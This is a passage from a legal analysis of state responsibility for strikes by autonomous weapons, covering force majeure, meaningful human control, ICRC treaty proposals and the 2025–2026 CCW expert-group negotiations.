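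Milanovic thinks that the mistake, even if honest, was unreasonable, and that Iran was responsible for violating the victims' human rights. Hathaway and Khan point out that IHL did not apply between Iran and the countries whose citizens died, because they were not at war.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two sets of proceedings, and a mistake matters differently in each. In July 2023 they sued Iran at the ICJ under the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty against attacks on civil aviation. The crimes it defines are intentional, so Iran's claim of human error could be an important defence. The four states filed their full case in October 2024, and Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction in January 2025. According to a chronology by PS752 Justice, a campaign by the victims' families, the objection suspended the proceedings on the merits.

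In January 2024 the four states also complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. They relied on the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. That rule contains no reference to intention, which makes a plea of mistake harder. The council rejected Iran's preliminary objections in March 2025, and the following month Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice (2025). Interfax-Ukraine reported that the four states filed their reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026. At that point neither body had ruled on whether Iran was responsible for shooting down the airliner.

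### Force majeure

A state that has breached an obligation may still be excused. Under Article 23 of the ILC Articles, force majeure applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes compliance materially impossible, not just difficult or expensive. The commentary's standard example is a storm that drives an aircraft into foreign airspace.

A state cannot use the excuse if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors. Otherwise it could neglect its military equipment and then plead that it had no choice when the equipment failed. According to the commentary, this holds even if the resulting injury was accidental. A state also loses the excuse if it assumed the risk of the situation occurring.

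Both exceptions are narrower than critics of autonomous weapons might like. According to the commentary, a state may still plead force majeure if it contributed unwittingly, through something it did in good faith but might have done differently in hindsight. A state assumes a risk only if it does so unequivocally and towards the states to which it owes the obligation. Deploying a system known to be imperfect may not meet that test.

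Force majeure matters mainly under strict rules. If a rule requires only reasonable care and State A took it, there is no breach to excuse. If State A was careless, its own carelessness will usually defeat the excuse. Even if the plea succeeds, State A may still have to compensate for material loss, because Article 27 leaves that question open. Deeks suggests that a state could owe compensation on this basis for a reasonable mistake. But Article 27 deals with excused breaches, and it does not clearly apply if the mistake means there was no breach.

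A sound, well-maintained rudder might jam in mid-flight and carry the aircraft over the border. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure of a weapon as force majeure, while a design fault that the army overlooked can make the state responsible for an inadequate weapons review. The rudder fits the first category if nobody could have expected it to fail and nobody could bring the aircraft down in time. A mistaken match fits it poorly, because nothing broke and the software applied the profile it had. Pacholska also warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error, since armies could then avoid responsibility for a great deal of foreseeable harm.

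A known error rate is a much worse basis for the plea. An error that the army's own tests predicted is not an unforeseen event, even if nobody could say which flight it would affect. The same is true of errors that recur in use. Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They concluded that the repeated mistakes were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them. These were mostly human errors, but de Silva de Alwis observes in *Because We Take Our Values to War* that AI mistakes also tend to follow patterns, which can come from the training data or the design. After two or three mistaken attacks on ambulances, State A could hardly call the next one an accident beyond its control.

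State A has its best chance of being excused if its aircraft was hacked. If an intruder has locked the crew out, the aircraft is beyond their control and they may be unable to stop it. Deeks accepts that a state with reasonable security might plead force majeure, but notes that others would reject the plea, arguing that anyone who uses autonomous systems should expect interference. The answer should depend on the particular weakness. Under Buchan's foreseeability test, a state that has seen an enemy trick its system and deploys it again unchanged is responsible if the trick works a second time. It would also have trouble describing the event as unforeseen under Article 23.

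State A would also have to show that the hack made compliance impossible. If the intruder had left the aircraft's self-destruct command working, the crew could still have prevented the strike. The excuse lasts only while compliance is impossible. If the crew regained control two minutes before the aircraft reached the ambulance and did nothing, State A could not rely on the hack to excuse the strike.

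## What changes when a person no longer sets the time, place and duration?

A crew that regains control two minutes before a strike can still prevent it. An army can deliberately give up that chance by launching an aircraft that nobody will watch or be able to recall. State A may argue that it cannot be held responsible for something it no longer controlled, and State B may reply that giving up control was itself the wrongful act. Both arguments depend on how much control people must keep. Since 2013, much of the debate on that question has used the phrase "meaningful human control".

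### Meaningful human control

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the British organisation Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. The organisation is named after the article of the First Additional Protocol that requires states to review new weapons. From April 2013 it published papers arguing that international law should require such control over each attack, so a general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough.

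In a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, explained in more detail what "meaningful human control" means. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control either.

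They derive several requirements from these. The technology must be predictable and reliable, and transparent enough for a user to find out why it did something. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate. A person must start the weapon while that information is still current, and someone must be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must be accountable for the result. An army can fail to meet these requirements long before a battle, for instance by buying a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

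Roff and Moyes accept that intervention may have to come within a tiny fraction of a second or within days, depending on the weapon, and that another system might intervene instead of a person. An automatic cut-off could therefore count towards control, which helps to explain how a fast naval gun might pass their test.

In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher of technology, still called the requirement of human control "little more than an empty box". They tried to give it content by asking why anyone wants human control, and developed their answer in a longer article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). The article gives people three roles. They must catch the machine's errors, remain in a position where a court could hold them criminally responsible, and make the decisions that affect human life, because a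 machine is not a moral agent.

In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person would rarely make such mistakes, so a human check may help catch errors even when a system is more accurate than soldiers on average.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think different weapons need different levels of control. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, and would require the two strictest unless states agreed on an exception.

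| Level | Who does what | When they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets planned in advance; some places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming rockets |
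| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Only within extremely narrow limits of time and space |

State A's aircraft operates at level 5 if nobody is supervising it. The closest real example in the article is the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that can spend up to nine hours searching an area for enemy radars. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to such long searches because civilians may enter the area after launch.

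They also have doubts about a much shorter search. In one mode, the British Brimstone missile finds its own target inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. The missile cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe there are targets in the box or risk wasting it. Even so, they see a "missing link" between the operator's decision and the choice of a particular target. But they do not object to a salvo fired at one identified line of tanks, even if the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, because the operator has effectively chosen the targets and the software only divides them up.

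The Dutch government took the more permissive view that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this might work for fixed targets known in advance, but not for a weapon that searches for targets as they appear. The state would still owe civilians a duty of care, but its personnel could no longer influence whether it met that duty.

Critics complain that the term "meaningful human control" is vague because so many versions of it exist. Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" is only a placeholder until states work out what kind of control is necessary. They admit that it may be hard to specify how much predictability or information is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the ambiguity partly an advantage, because governments that disagree about the details can at least discuss the same idea.

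That advantage helps diplomats more than it helps State B. IHL also has vague terms, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, but they appear in rules that states have accepted. A tribunal would have to identify a binding rule requiring meaningful human control before it could find State A in breach for lacking it.

### The American wording

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Department of Defense used in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and kept in the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clarify the older text.

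"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but judgment differs from control. An officer can exercise judgment by deciding that a weapon suits a particular area, and then have no influence over anything it does there. That would satisfy a natural reading of the American phrase, but it would meet Roff and Moyes's standard only if the officer's information stayed current and something could intervene in time.

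The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The same passage in the 2012 version referred only to a timeframe.

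The directive sets no maximum time or area. A ten-hour search of a whole district would meet this requirement if the commander intended it and tests showed that the aircraft would stay within those limits. The requirement therefore guards only against a weapon that departs from the plan. To guard against a bad plan, the Department of Defense relies on a separate instruction that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

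The directive is internal American policy, so another state could not bring a claim merely because an American unit had ignored it. It could still be useful evidence. If one large military requires its weapons to stop or request operator input when they cannot stay within their limits, State A will find it harder to argue that this safeguard was impracticable for its own aircraft.

### What counts as one attack

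Most of the targeting rules in IHL apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. The definition sets no boundary between one attack and the next. This matters far more when an aircraft with three munitions searches for several hours than when a pilot drops one bomb on one bridge, because the aircraft's whole flight could be one attack or each strike could be a separate one.

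The ICRC dates an attack from activation and treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack. On this view, an aircraft that strikes three times began all three attacks at launch, before anyone knew what the targets would be. The reason for using activation is that it is the last point at which people are certain to have a chance to assess whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC finds support in a 1996 treaty on landmines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks as soon as someone lays a mine.

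Saying that the attack begins when the sensor finds a match would be closer to ordinary speech, but it would not help State A much. Article 57 of the Protocol imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and officers who launch an armed aircraft to look for trucks are planning an attack on trucks, even if the attack begins two hours later.

Roff and Moyes are more worried that armies will define "attack" too broadly. An attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and the law does not fix how close together these must be. An army could describe a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, then claim that a person controlled it because a general had approved it. To prevent this, Roff and Moyes would require human control at the lowest level where someone must make a legal judgement. Under this rule, a weapon could not go from one attack to the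 next without a new human order.

This is stricter than the ICRC's reading, which would allow several attacks after one activation if the user could assess all of them in advance. The difference is smaller when the search is long or the area is busy, because advance assessment then becomes very difficult.

### Weighing harm without knowing the target

The proportionality rule in Article 51 requires weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, so someone has to make the comparison at a particular moment. A bomber crew can usually make it shortly before releasing the bomb, for one target in one place. State A's officers had to make it at launch for every strike that could follow.

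The expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change while the weapon is in flight. A truck that was alone on a country road at noon may be parked beside a crowded market at two. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that, with a weapon like the Harpy, the enemy may move a radar from an empty field to somewhere near a school or hospital. The military advantage can also disappear. In an ICRC example, a civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while they are using it, and destroying it afterwards is unlikely to bring any military benefit.

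There is also an old disagreement about how much an army may include in the comparison. Several states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, say it should consider the advantage from an attack "as a whole". Suppose an aircraft destroys five army trucks on empty roads and a sixth outside a full clinic. If the whole flight counts as one attack, State A could try to justify the deaths at the clinic by the value of destroying all six trucks.

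The ICRC would allow this only if the strikes were part of a single, finite operation. If an army sends loitering munitions against several radars to disable one air-defence system, it may judge each strike by what it contributes to that aim. Six trucks that happen to pass on the same afternoon have no such connection, so State A would have to justify the strike at the clinic by the value of the sixth truck alone.

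### Calling off an attack that nobody is watching

Under Article 57, an attacker must also call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A supervisor who recognised an ambulance on a screen would have to stop the aircraft.

If nobody is watching, however, State A could argue that nothing became apparent to anyone and so the duty never arose. Accepting this would reward it for not watching. The ICRC's position rules out much of this argument. It holds that attackers must keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible, and that neither advance instructions nor a timer or automatic shut-off is enough on its own to fulfil the duty to take precautions.

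State A also cannot simply say that its aircraft was too fast or too distant for anyone to intervene. According to the ICRC, an army cannot cite the nature of an autonomous weapon to justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If State A could have sent a remotely piloted aircraft and thereby reduced the danger to civilians, the law may have required it to do so.

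Artillery is not unlawful merely because a gunner cannot recall a shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, so there is little time for an ambulance to arrive. An aircraft that searches for five hours leaves much more time for circumstances to change. The longer the flight, the more an army needs either a way to intervene or a very good reason to believe that nothing relevant will change.

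### Two searches with the same software

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of misidentification depends on time and area. Suppose that two new civilian objects resembling the target profile, such as vans or ambulances, appear in each square kilometre every hour, and that the software has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a military vehicle.

The aircraft then examines *n* civilian objects, where *n* = 2 × area × hours. The chance that it misidentifies at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

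| | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 km² | 100 km² |
| Time | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Civilian objects examined | 4 | 2,000 |
| Average number of misidentifications | 0.04 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one | About 4% | Almost 100% |

In the large search, the chance of getting through all 2,000 objects without an error is about two in a billion. The chance of at least one error passes 50 per cent after 69 objects, which takes about 21 minutes over 100 km² but more than eight and a half hours over 4 km².

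The two searches use the same software in the same density of traffic. They differ only in area and time, both of which the officers chose. Engineers could in theory offset the larger search's added risk with better software, but they would have to cut the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 50,000 to bring the risk back down to 4 per cent. The officers can bring the risk down to the same level by choosing the smaller search, if the military task allows it.

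The example does not account for uneven traffic across the district, or for sensors that may perform worse at night or in rain. It also assumes that the aircraft inspects every object in the area, which a single aircraft might not manage over 100 km².

Real errors are also correlated. Software that mistakes one model of ambulance for a truck will probably do the same with the next ambulance of that model. If the average error rate stays at 1 per cent, this clustering makes a flight with no errors more likely, but a flight with any errors is more likely to have several. The large search would still average 20 errors.

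The calculation also counts every wrong match, but an aircraft with one warhead can strike only once and may find a real target first. In the large search, the software makes two wrong matches an hour on average. If enemy trucks also appear at random, twice an hour on average, and the software always recognises them, the first strike is as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as an enemy one. If enemy trucks are rarer, the first strike is more likely to hit a civilian vehicle. The officers therefore need good evidence that a large area contains targets before they choose it.

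These refinements change the figures, but the officers still chose the exposure. They did not know which vehicle the aircraft would strike or when, but they could estimate how many civilian vehicles it would meet. They could have found out when the roads were quiet, or waited for a report of an enemy convoy and searched only its route.

The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or when the user does not know what else might trigger a strike. On the assumed figures, the large search clearly fails this test. The small search is debatable because IHL does not specify an acceptable percentage. State A would have to explain why it needed the search and what it did to reduce the remaining risk.

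If no person sets the duration, the officers cannot calculate the chance of an error, because the calculation needs an end time. An armed vehicle that stays at sea indefinitely has no end time, nor does an aircraft that returns to recharge and then resumes its search. With any steady flow of civilian traffic, the chance of an error keeps rising towards certainty. The ICRC expects people to assess every possible strike in advance, but nobody can do that for a period without an end. Someone would have to stop the system at intervals and decide again whether to continue.

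### The limits the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is any weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which probably includes weapons that keep learning after activation. The other is any weapon that targets people directly. The treaty would limit how long all other autonomous weapons operate, over what area and how many times they can strike. Armies could use them only where there were no civilians or civilian objects.

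A user would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. Where this was not feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

The remaining restriction would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and not ordinary objects that an army is using. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a strike. The draft under discussion in Geneva no longer included this limit, and in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) the ICRC asked states to put it back.

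Most of these limits correspond to part of the calculation. Shorter flights and smaller areas reduce the number of civilian objects the aircraft encounters, and keeping it away from civilians reduces that number to almost zero. Restricting it to distinctive targets should lower the error rate, and a cap on strikes limits the damage from any remaining errors.

The ICRC does not propose a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. That is sensible, because an hour may be far too long over a city and unnecessarily short over the open ocean. But without fixed limits, State A and State B could disagree about whether a particular search was too large, even with the treaty in force.

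These limits are also proposals, and State A would not break the law merely by exceeding one. The ICRC believes that a rigorous legal review of each weapon should already lead to many of them. But it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing IHL requires, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

### No control, no responsibility?

The idea that nobody can be responsible for what they don't control is intuitive and has some support in writing about individuals. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. An officer who launches the aircraft over 100 km² does not control the destruction of this particular ambulance in that sense, because a slightly different route or a passing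 cloud might have spared it.

That officer may also lack the intent or knowledge that a criminal court would require. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear the resulting gap in criminal responsibility. They argue that making the state pay would not fill it, because a criminal conviction condemns an individual, while state responsibility mainly repairs damage. Their argument supports keeping enough human control to hold individuals to account, but it does not imply that the state owes nothing when those individuals have lost control.

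State A would have to extend the idea from its officers to itself. It could cite the scholars, mentioned by Pacholska, who require direct and effective control over a fully autonomous machine. It could add that without such control, no human influence connects the strike to the army.

Under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, the officers' conduct is attributable to State A because they belong to its armed forces, whether or not they could steer events afterwards. A state is responsible even for soldiers who completely defy it. If attribution required control over the weapon, an army could reduce its responsibility by cutting the radio link before launch, and the most careful armies, which keep the link, would be the most exposed to claims.

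Himmelreich's definition also does little to help State A if the outcome is described more broadly. In the large search, launching the aircraft makes it almost certain that the software will mistake some civilian vehicle for a target, and this would not happen without the launch. The officers control whether this danger exists, even though they do not control which vehicle is misidentified.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "control", which has several meanings in international law. "Effective control" is the test for whether a private group acted for a state. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that this support did not make the rebels' violations of IHL attributable to it. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The test is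 demanding because the rebels were not part of the American state and made their own choices.

In criminal law, the same words describe a commander's power over subordinates. Roff and Moyes explain that a commander without this power is not liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

| Kind of control | Who controls what | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | People control a weapon's use of force | The launch may breach IHL, but it is still the army's act |
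| Effective control of a private group | A state controls a particular operation by people outside its organs | The group's conduct is not the state's on this basis |
| Effective control in criminal law | A commander controls subordinates | The commander is not liable for failing to prevent or punish their crimes |

State B does not need the *Nicaragua* test against State A, because the soldiers who launched the aircraft are an organ of State A. The test could matter if State A had given the aircraft to a militia, but it would concern State A's control over the militia's operation, not anyone's control over the software.

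### Lost control as evidence of a breach

State B has a stronger argument if it accepts that nobody in State A could influence the strike and questions the army's decision to launch a weapon under those conditions. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict to "blind firing", which IHL already prohibits. On this view, the less control the officers kept, the more they needed to know at launch. Boutin reaches a similar conclusion through attribution, by looking to the decision to deploy when an operator's ability to override the system means little.

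The missing control is evidence of a breach, but not automatically a breach. State B still has to connect it to an existing rule, for example by showing that a live video link was feasible and that the officers did not use one. It could also show that they chose a duration of ten hours even though the enemy convoy was due in the first thirty minutes. The officers' planning documents would be the best evidence of that choice, if State B could obtain them.

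State A can sometimes answer such a claim. If it sends the aircraft over a stretch of open sea for twenty minutes to look for a type of warship that resembles nothing else in the area, its officers may be able to assess every likely strike even if they have no control after launch. The limits on time, place and target then provide much of the protection that supervision otherwise would. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept such "boxed autonomy" only if the box is small enough that the targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person, though existing IHL may be more permissive.

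State A might also argue that people would have done worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that future weapons might follow the law better than soldiers because they do not feel fear or anger. He acknowledged that the technical problems were daunting. If the software misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand and tired soldiers misidentify one in fifty, replacing the soldiers could be a precaution.

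That would be a good reason to use the software, but not necessarily to remove the person, whose check might still catch some errors. A human check can also introduce errors if the person rejects correct matches or approves everything without looking. State B would therefore have to show that a check was feasible and would probably have caught this error. That would be fairly easy if the aircraft had a camera and the ambulance had a large red cross on its roof, but much harder if a person could have seen only the same ambiguous radar signal.

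## What have states agreed about responsibility for autonomous weapons?

State A would find it harder to blame the software if its own diplomats had already agreed that responsibility stays with states and people. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2013, its parties agreed to hold the first informal meeting on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of the treaty's parties, later took over. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The main military powers have therefore assented to any text the group adopts, but these texts rarely go further than the most reluctant of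 them will allow.

### The statements of 2019 and 2022

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the treaty's parties endorsed. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for accountability in accordance with international law, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding, and "human responsibility" could mean an officer's guilt, a commander's duty or a government's obligation to make reparation.

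In the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group recognised that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one that involves an autonomous weapon, entails that state's responsibility. This restates Article 1 of the ILC Articles and applies it to autonomous weapons.

State B could use the statement as evidence of what states accept as law. No participating government blocked it, which suggests that governments think the ordinary rules cover these weapons. If State A had joined the consensus, State B could quote the statement against it. The statement created no law, since states were already responsible for their wrongful acts whatever weapon they used.

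State A could accept the whole statement and still contest State B's claim. The statement concerns wrongful acts, so it helps State B only after State B has shown both that the conduct is attributable to State A and that it broke a rule. It does not settle whether a mistaken match breaches the principle of distinction, or how closely the officers' launch must be connected to the strike.

### The draft of December 2025

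In 2023 the treaty's parties asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be a treaty or a political declaration. The group held 30 days of formal meetings on this over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single working document, which diplomats called the rolling text.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), in its version of 18 December 2025, opens with the condition that no part has consensus until the whole text does. Any government could therefore still reopen the wording. A tribunal might use the draft to trace where later wording came from, but State B could not cite it as something State A had accepted.

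Under the text's main clause on responsibility, states, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain "at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The clause was still in the text in March 2026, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed it. The coalition added that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

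State A might rely on the word "decisions" to accept responsibility for its officers' decision to launch the aircraft but argue that nobody decided to attack an ambulance. This argument is harder to make under the 2022 statement, which covers every wrongful act. Even under the December clause it is weak, because states remain responsible in accordance with applicable international law, which covers their acts and omissions as well as their decisions.

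### The final week

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September, delegations went through a revised draft paragraph by paragraph. According to an automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), the clause on responsibility now covered decisions about the *use* of the weapons, rather than decisions about the weapons in general as in the December version. It also treated the two terms separately, so that states and individuals would remain "responsible" while "accountability" could not pass to machines.

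Russia asked for both "responsible" and "accountable" in both halves of the sentence. The chair was willing, but the United States wanted time to reflect and said that delegations disagreed about whether "accountable" is a synonym for "responsible" or refers more narrowly to holding violators to account. The two can differ, because a state can owe reparation for a strike even if no individual faces proceedings. The chair left the point for further talks, and no delegation that spoke on the clause asked to delete it.

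The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The chair presented it the following week at a meeting to prepare the treaty's Review Conference. A second transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records the governments' own accounts at that meeting of what they had agreed.

| Point | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Draft debated in the final week | Adopted report, as delegations described it |
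|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to machines | Neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to machines | Accountability cannot; Russia asks to add responsibility | Includes measures on responsibility and accountability; France wants more work on applying them |
| Duration, area and number of engagements | States should limit all three, among other measures | A list of measures remains; campaigners fear it has become optional | Includes measures on how people exercise control; Panama says some practical guidance is missing |
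| Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed | "Control and human judgment", with humans exercising the control | Control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law |

The limits on duration and area were weak even in December, when the text said that states "should" ensure control through a list of measures. One measure was to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. A government that sent up an aircraft for ten hours would only have departed from a recommendation. In September, Stop Killer Robots warned that governments could now read the measures as optional. Sri Lanka objected to the new words "as feasible", which it feared could turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

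When the chair presented the adopted report, he spoke of "relevant measures" for exercising control but did not mention a limit on time, area or number of strikes. The report therefore does little to support State B's complaint about a ten-hour search. State B would do better to rely on the existing duties to take precautions and avoid indiscriminate attacks.

The change to "control and human judgment" removed the word "human" from before "control". A speaker from Nottingham University asked the group to put it back. According to the United Nations transcript of another session that week, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later said that people exercise that control "directly or indirectly".

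The word "indirectly" helps both sides in the ambulance case. State A can argue that its officers exercised control by choosing the profile, area and flight time, so it did not need a supervisor watching a screen. But if those choices count as control, State A can hardly also claim that the strike was outside its control and therefore nobody's act.

### What dropped out

Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", with important paragraphs deleted and a few delegations proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. The clearest loss was a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September because, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting, some governments could not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty,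 while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist.

The report also left out limits on machines that change their own instructions. The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning while in use. Turkey was still commenting on a sub-paragraph about mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, but a week later France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the report. The omission is unfortunate because lawyers disagree most about whether a machine's actions are still the state's when the machine has rewritten its instructions.

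France also said that the legal review of modified systems was missing, and the United States said the group had run out of time to agree when and how states should review modifications. The December draft had asked for a review whenever a change significantly affected how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. An army that updates its targeting software every month would need such a rule more than one that buys a weapon and never modifies it.

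The paragraph on incidents also became weaker during the final week. Under the December text, states "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and appropriate action after incidents that may involve violations of IHL. In the revised draft of 3 September, the chair cut the words about investigating, reporting and acting to avoid interfering in internal matters, and Britain remarked that the sentence now lacked an object. The United States proposed replacing "must" with "need to" because it did not think the sentence stated a current legal obligation. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", while Panama wanted to keep "must".

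Outside reactions were mixed. According to the headline of Morales's *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026), a report for the Spanish newspaper *Público*, the United Nations defines autonomous weapons but dilutes control over them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) expresses regret that the final text does not reflect all the group's progress, but treats the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

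### Which weapons the report covers

The group did agree on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which it had long been unable to do. Aurel Sari quotes the new wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog. It covers weapons and technological components that together can find, choose and attack a target without anyone operating them, "in a way that results in loss of life".

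According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair put the group's understanding on record a few hours before adoption. Under that understanding, whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If personnel have picked out a particular formation, that formation is a specific group of targets. If they give the system a category and it determines which objects in that category to engage, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

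State A's aircraft clearly fits the characterisation, because its officers loaded a profile of military vehicles but didn't select a specific vehicle. The chair explained that the characterisation covers any use of a system with the relevant capability, so the aircraft would fit even if it had destroyed an empty ambulance. A speaker from Nottingham University still objected to the emphasis on death, because IHL protects civilian objects as well as civilian lives.

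Sari is more concerned about networks. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that each component was necessary to the weapon. The adopted text refers to components "operating together". In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target may change from day to day, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. Armies might then have to include equipment in a weapons review merely because it could feed data into an attack.

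Little of this affects State B's claim for reparation. Even if State A persuaded a tribunal that its aircraft fell outside the definition, the same rules on attribution and breach would apply.

### Does the report create law?

The report is not legally binding. During the final week, Portugal said, "We are not codifying or developing new international law", and France reminded delegations that the text was not a treaty. The group recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how to continue. Panama stressed afterwards that the elements could not weaken existing duties, including the duty to guarantee accountability for violations of IHL.

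A non-binding text can still describe binding law, and the choice of verb may indicate where this one does. The United States said that it was using "must" only for sentences that it thought reflected a current legal obligation. No delegation objected on 3 September to the paragraph on individual accountability. The December version of that paragraph said that states must ensure such accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. State B could cite this as a sign that governments regard the duty as existing law, although the duty concerns holding individuals to account, not reparation between states.

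Turkey tried to limit such inferences. Shortly before adoption, it stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" applies to each state only to the extent of its existing duties. It added that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the wording as settled customary law. It also said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. If State A had made a similar statement, State B could rely on the report much less.

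The clause on machines, however, depends little on the report, because it follows from existing law. A machine has no obligations under IHL and cannot owe reparation, so a state cannot transfer its responsibility to one. The clause is compatible with Pacholska's proposal to attribute a machine's actions directly to the state, because the state would still be responsible. It is hard to reconcile with Lee's suggestion that a future system might need its own legal personality.

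### The vote in New York and the Review Conference

The main powers drew different conclusions from the consensus:

| Participant | View of the law | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law fully applies; no convincing case for additional restrictions | More discussion in the group, with each state choosing its own forms of human control |
| United States | States should clarify how existing IHL applies | Several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges of practice |
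| China | Rules for emerging technologies should continue to develop within the CCW | A mandate that all parties can accept |
| United Kingdom | The work should rest on IHL | A new mandate that builds on the report and keeps the consensus |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control, and the law needs to be clearer | Immediate negotiations on a protocol |
| ICRC | New binding rules are necessary | A treaty, with the draft elements as a baseline |

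Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the issues would not resolve them. In August the ICRC had urged governments to preserve the draft elements, and especially not to narrow the characterisation of autonomous weapons. Its president and the United Nations Secretary-General renewed their joint call for a treaty.

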